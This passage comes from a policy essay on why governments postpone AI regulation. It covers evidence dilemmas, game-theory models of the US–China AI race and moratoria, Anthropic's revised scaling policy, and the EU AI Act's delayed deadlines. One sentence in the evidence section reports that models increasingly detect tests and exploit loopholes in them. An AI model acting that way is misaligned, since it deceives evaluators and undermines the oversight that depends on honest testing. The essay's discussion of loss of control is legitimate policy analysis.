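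Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies", so the two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree mostly about limits on what companies may build and release. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on the measures both camps support, such as transparency and audits. If doubt about catastrophic risk were the main reason for delay in Washington, we would expect these measures to have passed first.

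### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge worried that society would come to depend on a technology before anyone understood it. In the evidence dilemma, the technology also keeps changing while researchers study it. A careful two-year study may accurately describe the dangers of a model that few people still use. Its findings could still help if the next model has similar weaknesses, but a government that insists on conclusive evidence about current models might never get it.

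The length of the wait depends on the risk. The report finds robust evidence on the harms of AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, so the need for more evidence is a poor reason to postpone rules on either. Evidence on risks from future abilities comes largely from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. It may also become harder to collect, because models increasingly detect tests and exploit loopholes in them. In the terms of the example, *p* could fall while *h* rises.

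The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma and calls AI "not simply another emerging technology", partly because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Fast adoption shortens the time in which a government can learn before a mistake affects many people, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who are mainly concerned with how long businesses take to reorganise around a technology. The panel avoids recommending policies, but at the launch the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

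### How to tell waiting from procrastination

A government that is really waiting for evidence can name the question it wants answered. For example, it might ask how much more a novice could do toward making a biological weapon with a frontier model than with a search engine, and how large a difference would justify a rule. No study could settle a question as broad as "Is AI dangerous?" Casper and colleagues criticise a proposal by 17 researchers, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, because its milestones are too vague. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, but a large one already existed, and it was unclear what would count as meeting the milestone.

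Waiting is also justified only if someone is funding research on that question and the researchers have access to the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and note that the best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports. More funding would help, but much of the missing information is in companies' records. If a government neither funds the research nor requires companies to share what they know, it has little reason to expect its decision next year to be better informed.

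Finally, officials should set a date for deciding and say in advance what they will do if the answer is still unclear. A law can also contain a trigger that responds to new evidence without another vote. A date for more discussion is not enough. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will produce another report for a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, but nothing obliges a government to decide anything there. Colorado's legislators set new dates for their AI law, but they postponed it because they could not agree on amendments, not because a study was under way. A government that reaches its date and asks for another year should have to explain why more research will answer the question when earlier research did not.

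## Why each government waits for the others

A patient government with good evidence may still put off an AI law because other governments have not passed one. This is a collective-action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all acted, but each has reason not to act alone. The American economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He challenged the assumption, common among social scientists, that people with a shared interest would naturally organise to pursue it. He pointed out that a worker gets the higher wage a union wins whether or not he joined, so a self-interested worker lets others pay the dues. Benefiting from others' action in this way, without contributing to it, is called free riding.

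Olson thought that large groups usually need compulsion, such as taxes, or rewards that only contributors receive, because one member's contribution changes little and nobody notices if it is missing. In a small group, one member may gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. By this reasoning, frontier AI should be one of the easier international problems to solve, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, whereas slowing climate change takes restraint from dozens of countries. But even two countries may fail to cooperate, depending on what each stands to gain.

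### Three sets of payoffs

Suppose two countries are each considering a rule that costs the adopting country 4 units in compliance and lost speed. The table shows one country's net gain under three assumptions about the rule's benefits.

| What the rules are worth | Both act | It acts alone | Only the other acts | Both defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's rule is worth 3 to both countries | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
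| Rules are worth 6 to each country, but only if both act | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| A country's own rule is worth 5 to itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each rule is worth 3 to both countries, each country does better by deferring, whatever the other does. If the other acts, it gets 3 by free riding instead of 2 by joining in, and if the other defers, it avoids losing 1. So both defer and get nothing, although each would have gotten 2 if both had acted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that makes it harder to design a pandemic virus with AI might create this situation, since it would protect people everywhere.

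If the rules protect people only when both countries adopt them, neither country has any reason to free ride. Each wants to regulate if the other will and to defer if the other won't, which makes this an assurance game. With these numbers, a country loses 4 by regulating and gains 6 only if the other regulates too, so it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will. A treaty can reduce the risk of acting alone by taking effect only once enough states have joined.

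If a country's own rule is worth 5 to it, it should adopt the rule whatever the other country does. A government in this position that says it is waiting for the rest of the world is either mistaken about its interests or making an excuse.

### Which payoffs fit AI

People who think a slowdown is hopeless often see AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, disputes this view and quotes two people who hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) would be "extremely unstable", because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. The writer Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if superintelligence is as powerful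 as its critics fear, building it would be the same act as using it, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

A report from the American research organisation RAND makes the disagreement more precise. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that are trying to build AI able to replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Accelerating improves a country's chance of arriving first, but it imposes a shared cost, *c*, on both countries. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

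(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

*A* is what the country that arrives first gets, *B* is what the second gets, and *x* is a cautious country's chance of arriving first when its rival accelerates. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth an extra 0.2 × 60, or 12. If both governments put the shared danger at 5, they will race. If they put it at 20, they are in an assurance game, where mutual caution is as stable as mutual haste. So two people can agree about how the race works but disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma, because one takes the danger more seriously.

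*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who favour racing have misread their own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the technology, and damage to liberal democracy. The paper concludes that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes cumulative dangers such as misuse.

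The blog post reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, *W* the value of winning and *D* the harm from losing control. Building it while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If nobody builds it, the value is zero because nothing changes. An agreement to hold back is therefore stable when (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* is negative. For a government that thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, this is true at any risk above 10%. Several heads of AI companies have publicly given estimates that high, and, according to the post, Xi Jinping has mentioned "loss of control" in a speech.

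Few people say one country should halt frontier AI alone. In both the RAND model and the blog post, a country gains nothing by holding back if its rival goes ahead, because the rival creates the danger anyway. Acting alone makes more sense for narrower rules. A country that bans AI-made sexual images of real people protects its own citizens whatever other countries do, and a government that requires developers to report incidents gets information it can use at home. A rival's behaviour is therefore a poor reason for not having such rules.

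### The self-interested case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states. Pausing removes that risk but slows a state down. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

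For equal rivals who are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The formulas then give these expected payoffs:

| | Expected payoff | If *C* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* | −0.03 |
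| It pauses, the rival races | 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C* | −0.19 |

With *C* at 3, this is an assurance game. If *C* is below about 1.6, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and if *C* is above about 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever its rival does. A government that trusts its rival to pause should therefore be willing to pause too if it regards a catastrophe as at least twice as bad as victory is good. That threshold is low when the catastrophe might be human extinction.

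A joint pause becomes easier if winning matters less or if states are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Either cutting the winner's advantage by 30% or doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

In the model, the leader also has more reason to pause than the laggard, because it can go carefully and still expect to win. A state with a 90% chance of winning an even race does best to pause, whatever its rival does, once *C* reaches about 1. Its rival keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7. Trump reasoned the opposite way in September 2026, when he said the United States had no cause to cooperate because it was ahead. If *C* is between those two thresholds, he could still be right to expect that the laggard would not reciprocate.

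The model's main weakness is how it defines a pause. States that "pause" keep working towards superintelligence at a safer pace, and one of them eventually wins. The moratorium that campaigners want would instead stop the work until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Suppose that a pausing state stops completely, so that a lone racer is sure to win, and that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state. The threshold for a stable joint pause then rises from 1.6 to about 2.3, which is still modest. But no value of *C* makes it worthwhile to stop alone. In the original model, stopping alone can be worthwhile only because the cautious state still has an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first and averting the disaster.

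The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If a government believes the risk is 5%, the threshold for a real stop rises from 2.3 to 9. They also point out that their model covers two players and a single decision, and that more players would probably make a pause harder.

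Roussel and colleagues end by arguing that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, but most of their evidence on governments is from 2023 and 2024. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Bletchley summit, whose successors moved away from safety. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. That affiliation may help explain their optimistic reading of the politics, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

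### Cooperation that continues

Governments make this decision repeatedly, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first row of the payoff table, two countries that keep their rules in force each get 2 every year. If one drops its rule, it gets 3 in the first year, but the other then drops its own and both get 0 every year after that.

Whether the threat works depends on the yearly discount factor, δ (delta), which is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now. Cooperating for ever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 if δ is at least 1/3. With the present bias of 0.5 used in the procrastination example, every later payoff counts for only half its discounted value, so δ must be at least 1/2 for the threat to work.

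Governments easily pass this test if judged by their official discount rates. The British Treasury, for instance, discounts most future benefits by 3.5% a year, which makes δ about 0.97. Cooperation can still fail for other reasons.

The threat only works if cheating is visible. If it takes two years to discover that a rival has dropped its rule, the cheat gets 3 twice, and cooperation holds only if δ is at least 0.58, or 0.67 with present bias. With a long enough delay, almost any government would gain by cheating. Other governments would easily notice if a rival dropped a published law, but they might miss a secret training run in a government data centre. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation needs ways of verifying what the other side is doing.

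Cooperation also depends on both countries expecting it to continue. If both know which year will be the last, neither has reason to cooperate in that year, since no punishment can follow. Knowing this, neither has reason to cooperate in the year before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end does less damage, but it still reduces the expected value of future cooperation. The AI race may have such an end, because the first country to reach a decisive level of capability might no longer care whether others cooperate. If a government thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will settle the race within a year, and it expects nothing from cooperation after that, its discount factor falls from 0.97 to about 0.39. That is still high enough to sustain cooperation if governments have no present bias, but too low if they do. So the belief that the race will soon be over can destroy cooperation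 even if it is false. An election can have a similar effect on a leader who expects to lose office.

Governments can cooperate when they face the same decision repeatedly, but repetition alone does not get cooperation started. Two governments that have always deferred regulation can keep deferring it indefinitely, each correctly expecting the other to do the same.

### Washington and Beijing

The relationship between the United States and China has most of these problems. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, both governments see AI as essential to their power in the world. Each believes the most advanced AI would give it an advantage that a rival could not match, and so sees a mortal danger if the rival gets it first. In the terms of the moratorium model, they believe that the winner takes nearly everything, the belief that makes racing most tempting.

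China's objection to inspections matters even if both governments would prefer a joint pause. Without inspections, each would have to guess whether the other was complying, and neither seems likely to be two-thirds sure. Wilkinson and colleagues add that rivals, and even allies, no longer agree on basic facts, so they might interpret the same test result differently.

One unwilling government is enough to prevent an agreement. Suppose China has the assurance payoffs and the United States has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The United States will put off regulation no matter what China does. China knows this, so it will put off regulation too, although it would have acted if the United States had. The result is the same if the two countries' payoffs are swapped, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour alone which of them is the obstacle, and each can sincerely blame the other.

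Governments can also use their rivals as an excuse to wait. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading AI companies often promote the idea of a race, which people frequently use as an argument against oversight. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the United States can regulate its industry at home if it chooses. A duty to report dangerous incidents would barely slow an American company and would not require Chinese inspectors, yet Congress had not passed one for frontier AI by late November 2026. Competition with China is a serious argument against stopping AI development, but it does little to explain the absence of such modest rules.

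Smaller countries wait for different reasons. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for chips, models and training data, and they put access to these ahead of regulation. Britain's government took a more positive approach to waiting in late 2026, when it prioritized international principles over its own AI bill.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Governments outside the AI race still worry about losing investment. In his Just Security essay, law professor Simon Chesterman says he thinks caution is rational for small jurisdictions, which have to follow the rules that larger ones make. He notes that no major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI, either because the threat doesn't seem immediate or because a ban might push the research elsewhere. A large, determined government can be less cautious. Between 2020 and 2023, China broke up some of its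 own technology companies, and investors lost trillions of dollars. Chesterman doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such losses.

The best evidence on whether regulation makes companies leave comes from pollution rules. A 2017 review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict rules reduced trade, employment and investment in heavily polluting industries, but that the effects were small compared with other influences on where firms produce. AI companies might respond more strongly, because a software team is much easier to move than a factory.

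Research on the EU's 2018 data protection law, the GDPR, is more relevant to AI and less reassuring. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some developers stopped offering their products, and moving abroad would not have exempted them, because the law protects people in the EU wherever the developer is. The finding suggests that strict rules can deprive a country of useful software even when companies cannot avoid the rules by relocating.

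The same feature can make rules spread. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect". California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers met them to sell cars there. Other states, and later the federal government, adopted similar limits. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, called the European version the "Brussels effect". Bradford argues that a rule spreads when the market is too large to abandon, companies can't escape the rule by moving, and making one product for everyone is cheaper than making several. Foreign governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own exporters already comply.

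Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training a leading model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for Europe. An EU rule requiring tests before release could therefore protect people everywhere. But a company can easily switch off a feature in one region or release it there later. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there, both citing European regulation. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", because many governments that might have copied the EU had turned away from strict rules or towards deals with the United States and China.

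That verdict may be too harsh for the narrower rules on frontier models. New York and California require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice has a similar provision. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace all three to voluntary frameworks that companies had already written. Governments seem more willing to copy a rule that leading companies already follow, because going first then puts them at little disadvantage.

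On the evidence, governments have less reason to fear regulating what companies sell than regulating what they develop. A company that leaves Europe still has to follow European rules on any model it sells there, but it could escape a limit on training by training the model elsewhere. Fear of losing the industry is therefore a much better argument against a moratorium in one country than against safety tests for products sold there. Even with product rules, a small country has less protection than the EU, because a company loses little revenue by giving up its customers.

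### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

AI companies face the same problem as governments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

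Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. And Anthropic could not by itself meet some of the safeguards planned for later models, since RAND considered the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

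Anthropic's new policy contains promises that depend on its competitors. The company will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will also delay until it matches them. This is how a company behaves in an assurance game, where it is willing to hold back if others do. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

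The old promise was also conditional, since from its second version the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund explain that the change is partly in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and reserve the right to relax them if others didn't follow, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in an assurance game because caution and haste are both stable, so companies may stay wherever they begin.

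Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, is more pessimistic about the competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that the situation does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. But rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also gain when others hold back, so he seems to mean that some companies don't want a joint pause either, in which case an agreement wouldn't benefit everyone. He also expects that pausing now would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

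Critics mostly accept that an unconditional pause would have been a mistake, but many object to how Anthropic handled the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes it harder for companies and governments to coordinate later. In LessWrong's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always presented such policies as a route to regulation and had mentioned escape clauses. Other commenters pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make if the company keeps going.

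Mowshowitz's objection is strong in an assurance game, because a company that has broken one promise will find it harder to convince rivals that it will keep the next. But the old promise may not have reassured them much. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also argue that if Anthropic is right that only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation than it had by March 2026.

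After Anthropic published its framework, the first of its kind, however, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, and legislators used these in writing laws. Competitors copied the parts that required little sacrifice, such as publishing a document and testing for dangerous abilities. At Seoul in 2024, many of them also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Keeping that promise could require a far greater sacrifice, and Anthropic has now withdrawn its own pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

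In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day, as companies in an assurance game might. But a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress seems unlikely to pass, so the appeal is weak evidence of what each would do if the others stopped.

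## How the European Union moved the dates of its AI Act

On 24 July 2026 the European Union published a law postponing the main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Many of these duties were due to apply nine days later. The AI Act, which contains them, had been in force for almost two years. But EU laws often enter into force long before their duties apply, which gives politicians time to change their minds.

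### The original timetable

The Act's official name is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in four stages:

- 2 February 2025: bans on certain uses of AI, and the duty on AI literacy
- 2 August 2025: duties on general-purpose models, and the deadline for national governments to name the authorities that would enforce the Act
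- 2 August 2026: most other duties, including those on transparency and on stand-alone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2027: duties on high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices

Stand-alone high-risk systems are used in areas such as education, hiring, policing and border control. Their developers must, among other things, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act addresses catastrophic risks from frontier AI mainly through separate duties on general-purpose models, so for frontier AI the postponement matters mostly as a test of whether the EU keeps to a deadline under pressure.

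### Missing standards and missing authorities

The high-risk duties are broad. For example, a system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, and technical standards are supposed to turn that into something an engineer can test. The Act presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the duties the standard covers, so the company doesn't have to prove each point separately. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards but did not finish them on time.

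Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. Caroli thinks that delays by the member states mattered even more, because the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. In November 2025, three months after the deadline for naming those authorities, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) still listed delays in appointing both them and the bodies that certify products.

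National governments also vote on changes to EU law, through the Council. So governments that had missed their own deadline could vote to postpone the companies' deadline, partly because they themselves were late. Their lateness was still a real problem, because without an authority to check compliance, careful companies would have paid to comply while careless ones ignored the law.

### The Commission rules out a pause, then proposes one

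By mid-2025 the Polish government had drafted proposals that included a possible "stop the clock" law, which would change only the dates. The EU had already used such a law to delay rules on companies' sustainability reports, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that on 3 July nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* names Alphabet, Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML among the companies that wanted the rules delayed by years.

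The Commission answered the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause" (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He said the deadlines were in the legal text and that there was "very little we can do about it". That was true only in the sense that the Commission cannot change a date by itself. It is the body that proposes changes to EU law, and Regnier mentioned in the same answer that a package of simplifying amendments was coming later that year.

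A journalist at the briefing also pointed out that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had been less definite. Earlier that week she had told Politico that the Commission would decide in August whether there should be a pause, depending on the standards. She expected the standards to be ready by then, but the journalist said they were not due until the summer of 2026, when the duties would start. Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

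In September 2025, a Commission official told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, which did not rule out a partial one (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft amendments contained no change to the AI rules. On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules that were only a year old.

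### From a condition to fixed dates

The Commission's proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The proposal made the start of the high-risk duties depend on a decision by the Commission. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, stand-alone systems would have six months to comply and AI built into products would have twelve. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

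The European Commission estimated that the AI amendments as a whole would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not publish an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares a proposal with alternatives. It called the changes technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But one alternative was to let the duties start on time and delay only the fines. The original Act had done this for general-purpose models, whose developers had duties from August 2025 but faced no fines under the Act for another year.

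Parliament's committees wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. They chose the two dates that the Commission had meant as the latest possible, and these became law. Fixed dates can make the duties start later than they would have under the Commission's version. If the standards had been ready in January 2027, the duties on stand-alone systems could have started that July, but now they cannot start before December, however early the standards arrive. But companies now know the date, and the Commission's judgment of readiness cannot affect it.

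Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Both wanted to adopt it before 2 August, when the original duties would otherwise have applied, so the approaching deadline hastened the postponement. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* remarks that publication came "at the very last minute". The whole process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

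Support had been broader in March, when Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The lower vote in June does not mean that many members had come to oppose the delay. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the conservative ECR group planned to abstain because the changes did not simplify the Act enough, and that three other groups also wanted more simplification. The Greens and the Left objected for the opposite reason, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

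### What moved and what stayed

| Duty | Original date | Date under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| The same marks, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
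| Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026.

The EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to frontier AI, although the chief executives had asked for a pause there too. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model's developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026 the Commission was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic over access to their latest models, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

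The law that postponed the high-risk duties also strengthened enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include an assistant such as ChatGPT. The office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and order it to give access to a system. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses. The office will need staff to use these powers. The Commission estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The final law promises "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

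### Systems that the delay may exempt for good

The effects of a 16-month postponement can last longer than 16 months, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. Such a system has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act included this exemption, but the later start date gives companies more time to qualify for it.

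Suppose a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk duties from its first day. Under the new dates, the company can keep selling it after 2 December 2027 without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The European Parliament and Council specify that a single unit on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model.

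Many AI systems change so often that they will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But a company that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

### Could the dates move again?

The new dates are unconditional, and neither the Commission nor a national government can change them alone. Another postponement would require another law, proposed by the Commission and passed by Parliament and the Council. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the 2026 law that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". But a preamble is not binding, and nothing in the law itself makes a second postponement harder than the first.

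Some of the reasons for the first delay could return. In September 2026, Raposo noted that CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards and that few bodies were qualified to certify products under several EU laws at once. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for how developers should monitor their systems after release. The original Act had called for the template by February 2026. If the Commission takes until September 2027, developers of stand-alone systems will have three months to apply the guidance.

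If a second postponement took as long to pass as the first, the Commission would need to propose it by about April 2027. But legislators can move faster. The 2025 law that delayed the sustainability rules took less than two months to pass.

Machinery is an exception to the fixed dates. The 2026 law removed AI in machinery from most of the Act and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, machinery may have no specific high-risk AI requirements to meet, even though nobody has voted for another delay.

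### A repair or a precedent

Many supporters of the change described it as a practical fix. Companies faced duties whose technical details were unfinished, and some countries had no regulator to answer their questions. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the law, said it extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". The limited scope of the delay supports this reading. The chief executives had asked for two years on two sets of duties, but the EU delayed only one set, by 16 months or less.

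Critics see a precedent, because the Commission insisted on the Act's legal deadlines and then proposed to move them less than five months later. A company that believed Regnier and immediately hired compliance staff paid for preparations that its less trusting competitors could postpone. The next time the Commission says a date will hold, companies will have less reason to believe it and prepare.

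Some supporters also had reasons for the delay that would remain even after the missing standards were finished. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, quotes Arba Kokalari, who led the work with McNamara. She told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and spoke of cutting red tape so that technology companies would stay in Europe.

Raposo objects that the delay gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain", because the Act's main problems are in its design and a later date doesn't fix them. For example, the standards are meant to work across fields as different as health care and policing, and she thinks a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless for another. A developer who could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

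She is right that moving a date does not produce a standard, but a delay can still solve the problem if the standards are only late. The amendments also changed some of the Act's content, for instance by narrowing which parts of a product count as safety components. Such changes may not make the Act clearer. Jean-Monnet-Saar, a European law site at Saarland University, published a commentary complaining that the Commission's proposed amendments were hard to interpret even for scholars who had studied the field for years. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, says the real test is whether Brussels uses the extra time to make the Act work better.

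The 2026 change looks more like an attempt to fix problems with the law than a retreat from regulation, mainly because it kept the duties on general-purpose models. But governments caused some of those problems and faced no penalty for it, so they could do the same again.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado has delayed its AI law twice and reduced it to disclosure duties, which are due to start on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the original law passed, none of its duties had taken effect. The EU made fewer changes to the content of its high-risk duties, but it has also given opponents another year to seek more changes.

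South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned, but the science ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. The duties are already law, so companies have to work out what they require, with advice from the ministry. The fines are small in any case, at most 30 million won (about $20,000).

A grace period probably weakens a law less than moving its start date does, but it is easier to prolong. The EU needed votes in Parliament and the Council to move its dates, while the South Korean ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year and could extend it beyond January 2027 without the legislature's approval.

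## How AI bills stall in Britain and the United States

Neither Britain nor the United States has passed a national law on frontier AI, so neither has had a start date to postpone. British ministers have promised a bill since 2024 but have not introduced one. Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills, but none had become law by late November 2026.

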